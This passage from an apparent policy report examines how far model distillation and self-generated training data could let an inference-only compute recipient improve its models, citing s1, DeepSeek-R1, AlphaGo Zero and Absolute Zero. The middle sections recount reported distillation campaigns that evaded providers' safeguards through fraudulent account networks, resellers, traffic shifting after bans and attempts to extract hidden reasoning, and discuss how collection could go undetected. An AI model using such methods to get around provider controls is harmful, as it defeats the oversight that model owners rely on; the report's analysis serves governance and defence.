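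This is the most worrying result for a provider. A recipient that owned a large base model but had little computing power for reinforcement learning could get most of the benefit of that learning by training on a finished teacher's text. The training would take about as much arithmetic as it did for the 32-billion-weight student, since V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. But all 671 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 1.3 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of 16 H100s, so the recipient would need a larger cluster than MIRI's threshold allows.

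### A thousand examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer examples. The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. Two Qwen models then attempted the questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts, and the team dropped every question that either Qwen model got right. From the rest, it chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those on which Gemini had reasoned at length.

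Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 accelerator-hours. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0, or from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. When the model tried to stop reasoning at test time, the software added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and found a mistake. This raised the total to 17 problems, compared with 18 for Gemini itself.

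Muennighoff and colleagues set their result beside those of other students with 32 billion weights. The table gives the scores without the extra reasoning.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | none | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
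| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| s1, trained on the whole collection | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on the whole collection took 394 accelerator-hours and gave no clear gain over training on the chosen 1,000 examples. (At that rate, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would occupy 16 H100s for two weeks, about twice the estimate from FLOP.) The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand picked at random from the collection gave a score of 36.7 on AIME 2024, and training on a thousand picked only for variety gave 26.7, no better than the untrained model. The test has 30 problems, so differences of one or two problems mean little, but these differences are larger.

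The 1,000 solutions also took more inference than writing them alone. Gemini wrote 59 solutions for each one that the team used, and the two Qwen models and Claude had to process the collection. A recipient would have to use its allocation for all of that extra work.

### Merging many attempts into one answer

*Compute as Teacher* also turns extra inference into better training text, without a stronger teacher. Jayalath and colleagues had a model write eight answers to the same question. A frozen copy of the starting model then read all eight and wrote a single reference answer that reconciled them. When the attempts disagree, the merged answer can combine a correct step from one with a useful check from another.

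On MATH-500, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights was right 79% of the time with a single attempt and 81% when the most common of eight answers was used. Merging the eight attempts raised this to 85%. The merged answer differed from the most common one on about 5% of questions, and was right in 86% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, the merged answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. When the copy saw only one attempt, it scored 80%, so most of the gain came from comparing several.

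The team then used the merged answers as references for reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a rollout scored 1 if its final answer matched the reference. For health questions, where no program can check an answer, the frozen copy wrote at least five yes-or-no criteria from the reference, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which criteria each rollout met, and the score was the share met. Across three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, scores rose by up to 30% on HealthBench, a test of health advice, and by up to 33% on MATH-500. These gains are relative, and the models were tested on the same 500 mathematics problems they had trained on, though they trained without seeing the answers.

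Without weight refreshes, an allocation could take over only the merging, the criteria and the judging, which add modestly to the cost of generating the rollouts. Jayalath and colleagues also tried the version that a recipient could run with no refresh at all, training the student directly on the merged answers. It did worse on all three models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the HealthBench score was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for reinforcement learning. Gains also levelled off once a model's eight attempts began to agree, since the copy then had little to reconcile. (How far a model can go with no teacher better than itself is a larger question than this experiment can settle.)

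### How much the student already knew

The gain from a thousand examples looks less surprising if the student could already reason and only had to learn when to do so. Muennighoff and colleagues favour this explanation. They suppose that the trillions of tokens their model was pre-trained on included large amounts of reasoning, and that their examples activated an ability it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, describes the ability as "latent in pretrained weights".

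Some of the evidence supports this. By Claude's grading, only 53.6% of the thousand solutions reached the right answer, so the student probably learned ways of working, such as checking its steps and trying another approach, more than mathematics. DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning alone also supports this. The 671-billion-weight base model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 with no worked solutions to read during that training.

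DeepSeek worried that its base model might have picked up reasoning from OpenAI answers on the web, so it repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. So a model that had never read another model's long reasoning could still learn to reason, though its score stayed low. A newer 7-billion-weight Qwen model reached 55.5% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

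The teacher's quality also seems to matter, which is hard to explain if examples only bring out abilities the model already has. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are the same size and learned from 17,000 examples each, but Bespoke-32B, whose teacher was R1, solved 63.3% of AIME 2024, while Sky-T1, whose teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, solved 43.3%. DeepSeek's student did better still with 800,000 examples, although the comparison is loose because it started from the base version of the model. Most likely, a small set of examples brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, and a better teacher and much more text add to them.

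On either reading, a small amount of text produces a large gain in capability only when the student model has already been trained to a high level. The gain is also likely to shrink once the student has learned to reason. INTELLECT-2 started from a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and it gained little from more. A recipient that starts from a recent open model already trained to reason is unlikely to see its score double after 26 minutes of training.

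### Where the gains stop

Most of these tests closely resemble the training material. The *s1* collection included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and its main test was the 2024 AIME. Both teams removed examples that shared runs of words with the test questions, but DeepSeek acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases.

The published gains are uneven across subjects. DeepSeek points out that its smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat the best closed models that did not reason at length, which was true in mathematics. It scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on science questions (33.8 to 49.9) and programming (16.9 to 32.9). A small model can apparently learn a method for competition problems, but has less room for the facts that science questions require.

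Narrow training can also make a model worse at other things. When DeepSeek trained its base model only on reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning, the model's score for following instructions fell from 58.6 to 46.6. INTELLECT-2 showed a smaller loss of the same kind. DeepSeek included general examples in the 800,000 partly to prevent this, and the base model it trained on the full set scored 78.1. A recipient would need text for every kind of work it cared about, and an open model can also write that text.

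There is little evidence about agent tasks. Nearly all of DeepSeek's examples are a single question and answer, which DeepSeek says may limit R1 in longer exchanges. DeepSeek tested its student models on mathematics, science and programming puzzles, none of which involves working with tools over many steps. The large base model trained on the same set scored 45.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, compared with 42.0 for V3, but the test set-up did not let it act freely as an agent. Cursor's and Cognition's gains on agent tasks in 2026 came from runs with frequent weight refreshes, so they don't show what a fixed model's text could do by itself. Records of an agent's work are also text, and a recipient could keep only those in which the task succeeded. It is less certain that the student could then recover from mistakes the teacher never made.

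A student's size limits how well it performs, but this matters less as students grow. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's Qwen student with 7 billion weights scored 27 points higher than the one with 1.5 billion. The score rose by another 14 points at 14 billion weights, but by only 3 more at 32 billion. The Llama student with 70 billion weights scored slightly lower than the largest Qwen student, perhaps because it began from a different model family. Scores on science questions kept rising with size. The two smallest Qwen students began from versions that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which probably raised their AIME scores.

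Larger students were limited by their teachers. The 32-billion-weight student stayed 7 to 9 points below R1 on the three harder tests, and s1 came within one problem of Gemini on AIME only with the extra reasoning. The clearest case of a student surpassing its teacher was the base model of equal size, for which DeepSeek had filtered out the wrong solutions and added other data. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that surpassing its teachers may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

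A 32-billion-weight model trained to copy R1's skills therefore lets a recipient do nothing new while it still has R1 on its allocation. But the recipient can keep the smaller model and run it on its own hardware after the allocation ends, or improve it with further reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expected to help its student models substantially. The recipient's best model improves only if the recipient has a large base model of its own that lacks this training, or if it can filter and combine text from several teacher models into something better than any one of them would usually write.

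### Running the teacher on the allocation

Muennighoff and colleagues had to send the s1 questions to Google to get Gemini's solutions. A company that answers such requests can see them, count them and cut off the customer. American developers allege that rivals have used such requests to copy Claude and OpenAI's models. The recipient of an inference-only allocation can avoid sending requests to another company by running an open-weight teacher, a model whose owner has published its weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a permissive licence, along with instructions for running it on 16 H800s. For a second version of their data, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. The share of correct solutions rose from 53.6% to 63.0%, and they describe the resulting model as better than the first.

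Serving R1 or a newer open model on an allocation would be ordinary, and no outside company would have a record of the prompts or answers. The provider would have no reason to object unless the agreement restricted which models could generate text for whom.

The recipient would not need to set aside much capacity. Patel and AJ knew in mid-2025 of at least one laboratory that generated synthetic data on inference clusters its customers were not fully using. Operators have to build for the busiest hour, so such work costs them little. An allocation large enough for a country's hospitals and firms at midday would have idle accelerators every night. DeepSeek's 5,000 hours amount to about five nights' work for 128 accelerators, the group size that Scher and Thiergart proposed to restrict with slow connections.

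## Disputes over copying frontier models through their public services

A recipient can run an open-weight teacher on its own allocation, but to get text from the strongest closed models it has to send prompts to the companies that own them. Since early 2025, American developers have accused Chinese rivals of collecting training data in this way. A service's owner sees more of its users' activity than an inspector would under most proposals, so these disputes are evidence of how well anyone can distinguish collecting training data from ordinary use.

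### OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI began raising concerns privately and, with its partner Microsoft, began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data from OpenAI's models without permission (Taipei Times, 2026). David Sacks told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models. Later that year, the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood (2026) quoted this finding in testimony to the committee for the America First Policy Institute.

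DeepSeek came closest to responding in its R1 report, where it wrote that answers from OpenAI's models had reached V3 through ordinary web pages. That could explain why a DeepSeek model sometimes sounds like one of OpenAI's, but it leaves open whether DeepSeek's staff also collected answers directly.

OpenAI made that more specific claim on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House committee. It said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI conceded that distillation had persisted and grown more sophisticated despite its efforts to stop it. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called this "part of the CCP's playbook".

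Google complained at about the same time. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini.

### Anthropic's report of February 2026

The first detailed accusation came eleven days after OpenAI's memo, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had used services that resell access through large networks of accounts.

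DeepSeek's campaign came to just over 150,000 exchanges. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude for worked reasoning on many kinds of task. In others, it used Claude as the grader in reinforcement learning, scoring answers against a list of criteria. It also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions into forms a Chinese censor would accept. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, nearly all about coding and tool use.

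Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

### Accusations and answers since February

Governments then took up the dispute. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged in a memo quoted by ASIS International that China was using tens of thousands of accounts to extract capabilities from American models. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in November, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where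 it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to such theft.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories and much larger volumes. Anthropic said Alibaba ran the largest campaign, making more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to help train its Qwen models. It said Moonshot made 23 million in the same months, and DeepSeek made 12.1 million in 14 days of July, about 80 times its whole February total. Anthropic also said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and kept replies for training.

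On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of extracting "billions of tokens" from U.S. AI companies since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the agencies wrote, described distillation as the core of the firms' strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had also warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain its models.

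On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of involvement in a coordinated attempt to extract the text, hidden from customers, in which OpenAI's reasoning models work through problems. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on two days in late July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI shut the operation down on 28 July. OpenAI said that people working on Moonshot's behalf were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it did not know whether all of it was connected.

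The accused companies have said little in public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then thought it "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about Anthropic's claims in October. In recent months, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, according to a person who described the discussions to Reuters.

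The most recent accusation has the least evidence behind it. In late October, The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody had published logs, account records or training data to support this, and that two models can sound alike even if neither learned from the other.

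### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" on several grounds. Requests came from linked internet addresses, and some DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

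Computer-crime investigators ordinarily use this kind of evidence, and it is more than OpenAI offered in September. At that time, OpenAI gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding details for security reasons. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's evidence either, because the logs contain customers' data and publishing them would show the collectors how to avoid detection. The accusers also stand to gain, since the accused companies release cheap models that compete with theirs, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for the export controls it already supported.

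The counts are harder to trust than the attribution. The reselling networks mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. The counts depend on how these requests were sorted, which outsiders can't repeat. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development, and an engineer could send hundreds of requests a day that way without collecting any training data. Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts set the campaigns apart from normal use. This is plausible for most of the traffic, but it doesn't establish an error rate.

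The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but they do not distinguish between versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Moonshot could have run that model on its own machines without using OpenAI's service, so its presence on the list is not evidence of covert access. The accusation as a whole may still be right, but several people seem to have compiled the lists.

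Most of the evidence that outsiders can check concerns openly disclosed conduct. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba's researchers published a similar method the following April. These documents show that distillation from American models was common in China, but not that any company ran a campaign of millions of exchanges.

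### What the reported volumes could teach

Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, so the estimated amount of text depends on the assumed length of a reply. The table uses both 1,000 tokens, which is a moderately long answer, and 5,355 tokens, which is the average for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

| Company | Period or report | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 5,355 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
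| DeepSeek | February report | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February report | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 18 billion |
| MiniMax | February report | 13 million | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.4 billion | 2 billion |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion | 810 billion |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 23 billion | 123 billion |
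| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 18 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 65 billion |

MiniMax collected more than DeepSeek's set of 4.3 billion tokens on either assumption. But MiniMax's 70 billion tokens would be less than half a percent of V3's pre-training text, and even Alibaba's high figure is only about 5%. The larger campaigns could have supplied all the worked examples a developer would want for post-training, but none of them could have replaced pre-training, so a company would still need a strong base model to train on the text.

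A single software task also takes many exchanges, because a programming agent sends a new request after each step, such as opening a file or running a test. If a typical task takes 50 steps, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges amount to about 260,000 finished tasks, and the replies are much shorter than a worked proof. That is still a large collection for training an agent, and it covers a kind of work that was almost absent from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

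Some of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced grades rather than text to imitate, so they have to be judged differently. A grade may take only a few tokens, and it is useful only together with the student's own rollout. If all 150,000 were grades, they would have covered about 290 of the more than 10,000 updates in the reinforcement-learning run that DeepSeek compared with distillation. DeepSeek could have made them cover more updates by training a scoring model on them. Training the scoring model for R1 took at least 264,000 judgements from V3, so 150,000 would have been enough for a smaller version. If all the exchanges were worked solutions, they would have equalled about a fifth of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Either use could help a model, but the total does not support the idea that Claude taught DeepSeek's models most of what they know.

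The September figures also cover several uses. Zhipu used Claude to judge outputs, filter training data and tidy transcripts Zhipu had already collected. Anthropic says most of the more than 3 million exchanges over ten days were for tidying. Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild programming environments from records of its own customers' sessions. Such work improves a data set without making it much longer.

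OpenAI's case involved far less material. Even if each of the 16,000 prompts had drawn out 5,355 tokens of hidden reasoning, the total would be 86 million tokens. OpenAI said the attempts were not necessarily successful and gave no success rate. But Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain from only 1,000 solutions, so a small number of good transcripts can matter.

### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

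A US official told Reuters that the government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. If text from a better model explains most of the narrowing, an inference-only allocation that can produce such text is worth far more to its recipient.

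Sceptics can point out that DeepSeek's base model learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and that collecting answers, however many, could not have replaced its pre-training. Chinese companies have also published many of their methods, which other developers have checked and adopted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

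Those on the other side reply that the companies would not have gone to such trouble for something of little use. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' development, and they call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, including gains in biology and cyber security from exchanges that contained little on those subjects, but it gives no scores.

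The scale of collection shows that the companies valued the text, but not how much of their progress came from it. Measuring that would require the same developer to train the same model with and without the collected text, and the companies that could run this comparison have no reason to publish the result. On the evidence available, distillation probably explains a good part of the improvement in particular skills, such as programming with tools, where the campaigns concentrated and useful examples are expensive to make. It explains much less of the base models' underlying ability. The reported collection by MiniMax and Moonshot came before several of their strongest releases, which fits this view but doesn't prove it.

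Anthropic also argues, less convincingly, that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because collecting text on this scale requires advanced chips. But Anthropic's own chips generated the replies. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 32 billion active weights on 70 billion tokens once takes about 15,000 H100-hours, or 39 days on 16 H100s, the largest number of chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A developer would need many more chips if it then used the text in reinforcement learning, which may be what Anthropic had in mind.

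### The legal position

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely do it with their own models. The clearest objection to copying a rival's model is contractual. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. But a contract binds only those who accept it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so SenseTime may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those transcripts. Where a laboratory did open accounts, Anthropic would have to sue a company in China over accounts in other people's names.

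Trade secret law is more likely to protect a model's hidden reasoning than its ordinary answers. American federal law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Hidden reasoning may qualify because the companies withhold and encrypt it, but an answer sold to any customer hardly does. The statute also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which would cover using a false identity. However, it expressly permits reverse engineering, and a defendant would argue that learning from a model's replies is reverse engineering.

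Copyright is the weakest ground for a developer's claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to receive copyright in the United States, and a reply that Claude writes has none. OpenAI's terms also assign its rights in an output to the customer who requested it. The developers' own use of copyrighted work makes their position awkward too. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded their works in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models.

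The American government has more direct means than the courts. Bessent mentioned both sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which American companies may not export controlled goods without a licence. Neither would require a judge to decide whether distillation is theft.

### What the owners saw and what they could stop

The models' owners took a long time to stop the collection of outputs, even though they could see every prompt. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek in January 2025 and was still reporting the problem to Congress thirteen months later. MiniMax had made 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's models by the time Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic then strengthened its detection, but Alibaba's far larger campaign followed within months, reaching nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved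 its traffic to another group.

Detection was difficult partly because no single account stood out. The February totals average about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a week or two, and OpenAI's late-July spike averaged four prompts per user. Anthropic says the pattern becomes visible only when similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, concentrated on whatever is most useful for training. Strict controls also had a commercial cost. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that companies monitored misuse "with mixed success" because they had to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

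The owners did better once they limited what others could extract from their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data collected by 90 to 99%. The methods included closer control over where Claude's reasoning could be sent, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and usage limits and bans for persistent offenders. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, collectors now got 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, and Anthropic put the classifier's false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the company had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

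These are Anthropic's own early measurements, and the company expects the contest to continue. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic admitted it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. Even a 99% cut in a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave 1.5 million exchanges, roughly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six student models. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said the restrictions had simply pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they found looser.

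The provider of an inference-only allocation would be worse placed than Anthropic to detect or prevent the collection of training data. Most of the signs that exposed the collectors concerned their identity: linked addresses, shared payment methods, and accounts in false names. A recipient using its own allocation has authorized access and no need to hide its identity. The provider also could not hide the model's reasoning from a recipient running an open-weight teacher, because the recipient holds the weights and can read every token the model writes. The provider could still examine the volume and content of the prompts, but the proposed schemes that protect customers' privacy would give inspectors little access to the content.

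The volumes would also be easy to reach. At the rate DeepSeek achieved when generating its own examples, 70 billion tokens, the equivalent of MiniMax's whole reported campaign, would take about 81,000 accelerator-hours, or 26 days on 128 accelerators.

If Anthropic is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed real customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies as training data, so the prompts need not look suspicious either. A recipient that served hospitals and firms from its allocation could also keep the replies from every conversation for training, and neither the prompts nor the machines that answered them would show which replies it had kept.

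## How far a model can improve on data it generates itself

A recipient can bring its own model close to the level of a stronger one by training on the stronger model's text. But if the recipient is already running the best model it can get on its allocation, it has nothing better to copy, and any further gain has to come from the output of the model it already has. An allocation is a greater risk to the provider if it lets the recipient move ahead of existing models than if it only helps the recipient catch up.

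### What a grader adds

A model learns almost nothing from an unselected sample of its own text. Suppose the toy model has w = −2.2 and so answers "7 × 8 =" with "56" 10% of the time. In a batch of its replies, one line in ten reads "56" and pushes w up by 0.9. The other nine read "54" and push it down by 0.1 each, so the pushes cancel. A grader that multiplies 7 by 8 can add new information by removing the wrong lines. Only the upward pushes then remain, and one update with a step size of 1 raises w to −1.3 and the success rate to 21%.

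The same method works on a large set of problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and the recipient generates 16 attempts at each. About 1,600 of the 16,000 attempts are right. The chance that all 16 attempts at a problem fail is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, so the right attempts cover about 815 problems. If the recipient keeps only the right attempts, the training set has no wrong answers, even though the model gets 90% of its attempts wrong.

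Nearly all the computing in this example could run on an inference-only allocation. If the outside cluster receives only the 1,600 successes, a tenth of the text, and trains on them once, generating the 16,000 attempts takes 77% of the FLOP by the usual rule of thumb and more than 96% of the accelerator time at the efficiencies assumed earlier.

Extra inference also lets a model solve harder problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, 16 attempts produce at least one solution 1.6% of the time, while 1,000 attempts do so 63% of the time. If each attempt uses 5,000 tokens, 1,000 attempts take about six accelerator-hours at the speed DeepSeek reached when it generated its own examples.

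An average success rate of 10% can arise in very different ways. A model that always solves 100 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the rest also produces 1,600 right attempts, but it learns little from them. In less extreme cases, the selected attempts still lean towards easy problems. Sixteen attempts yield eight solutions on average for a problem the model solves half the time, and 0.16 for one it solves 1% of the time. The recipient can reduce this bias by keeping only one or two solutions per problem.

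Grader errors do the most damage on hard problems. If a model solves 10% of 16,000 attempts, and the grader accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, the training set contains 1,600 right attempts and 1,440 wrong ones, so 47% of it is wrong. If the model solved 70% of attempts, the same grader would accept 11,200 right attempts and 480 wrong ones, so only 4% of the training set would be wrong.

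### Self-play in Go

The most dramatic improvement from self-generated data came in 2017, when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) describes the training as a repeated cycle. DeepMind started with a network with random weights that took in a board position, gave a probability for each possible move and estimated who would win. Two copies then played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the players much stronger than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network guided a better search in the next round.

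After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, with an Elo rating of 5,185. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, and the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the same network with search, which was rated 2,130 points higher.

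Thomas Anthony and colleagues arrived at this cycle independently in 2017 and called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. Go suits the method unusually well because the rules provide a perfect grader that needs almost no computation, and a copy of the network is always an opponent of the right strength. The cycle also needs frequent weight refreshes. By Ord's count, AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes.

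### R1-Zero

The best-known case in language models is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded correct results and use of the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 updates with 512 rollouts each, and its figures imply a set of about 208,000 problems. The run took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or about 101,000 accelerator-hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, less than 4% of the $5.6 million it quoted for training V3.

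The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, using the figure from the first version of DeepSeek's report. On the hardest of five levels in a standard mathematics test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, and scores jumped at that point.

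Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account of the same work, that a base model already has a large capacity for reasoning, and that a developer needs hard questions, a reliable grader and enough computing power to bring it out. An inference-only allocation would supply much of the computing power. R1-Zero had no teacher, but it still relied heavily on people, who supplied the questions and their answers.

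R1-Zero also depended on weight refreshes. The generating machines received about 650 versions of the model over the run, one every 18 minutes. A recipient that could not refresh the weights could still repeat the first stage, sampling the base model and keeping the correct answers. To go further, it would have to train the model and load the new version.

### Problems the model sets itself

A model can also write its own problems, which removes the need for human-written ones if a program can check the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both propose and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The model is given two of these and has to work out the output, find an input that gives it or write a program that fits the examples. Running the code checks the answer.

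The trainer rewards the model for proposing problems of useful difficulty. The solver attempts each proposed problem several times, and if its average success rate is r, the reward is

reward = 1 − r, if r is between 0 and 1; otherwise 0

A problem that the solver gets right 10% of the time therefore gets a reward of 0.9, and one that it always or never solves gets zero. This rule screens out problems that would waste generation in GRPO by producing uninformative groups.

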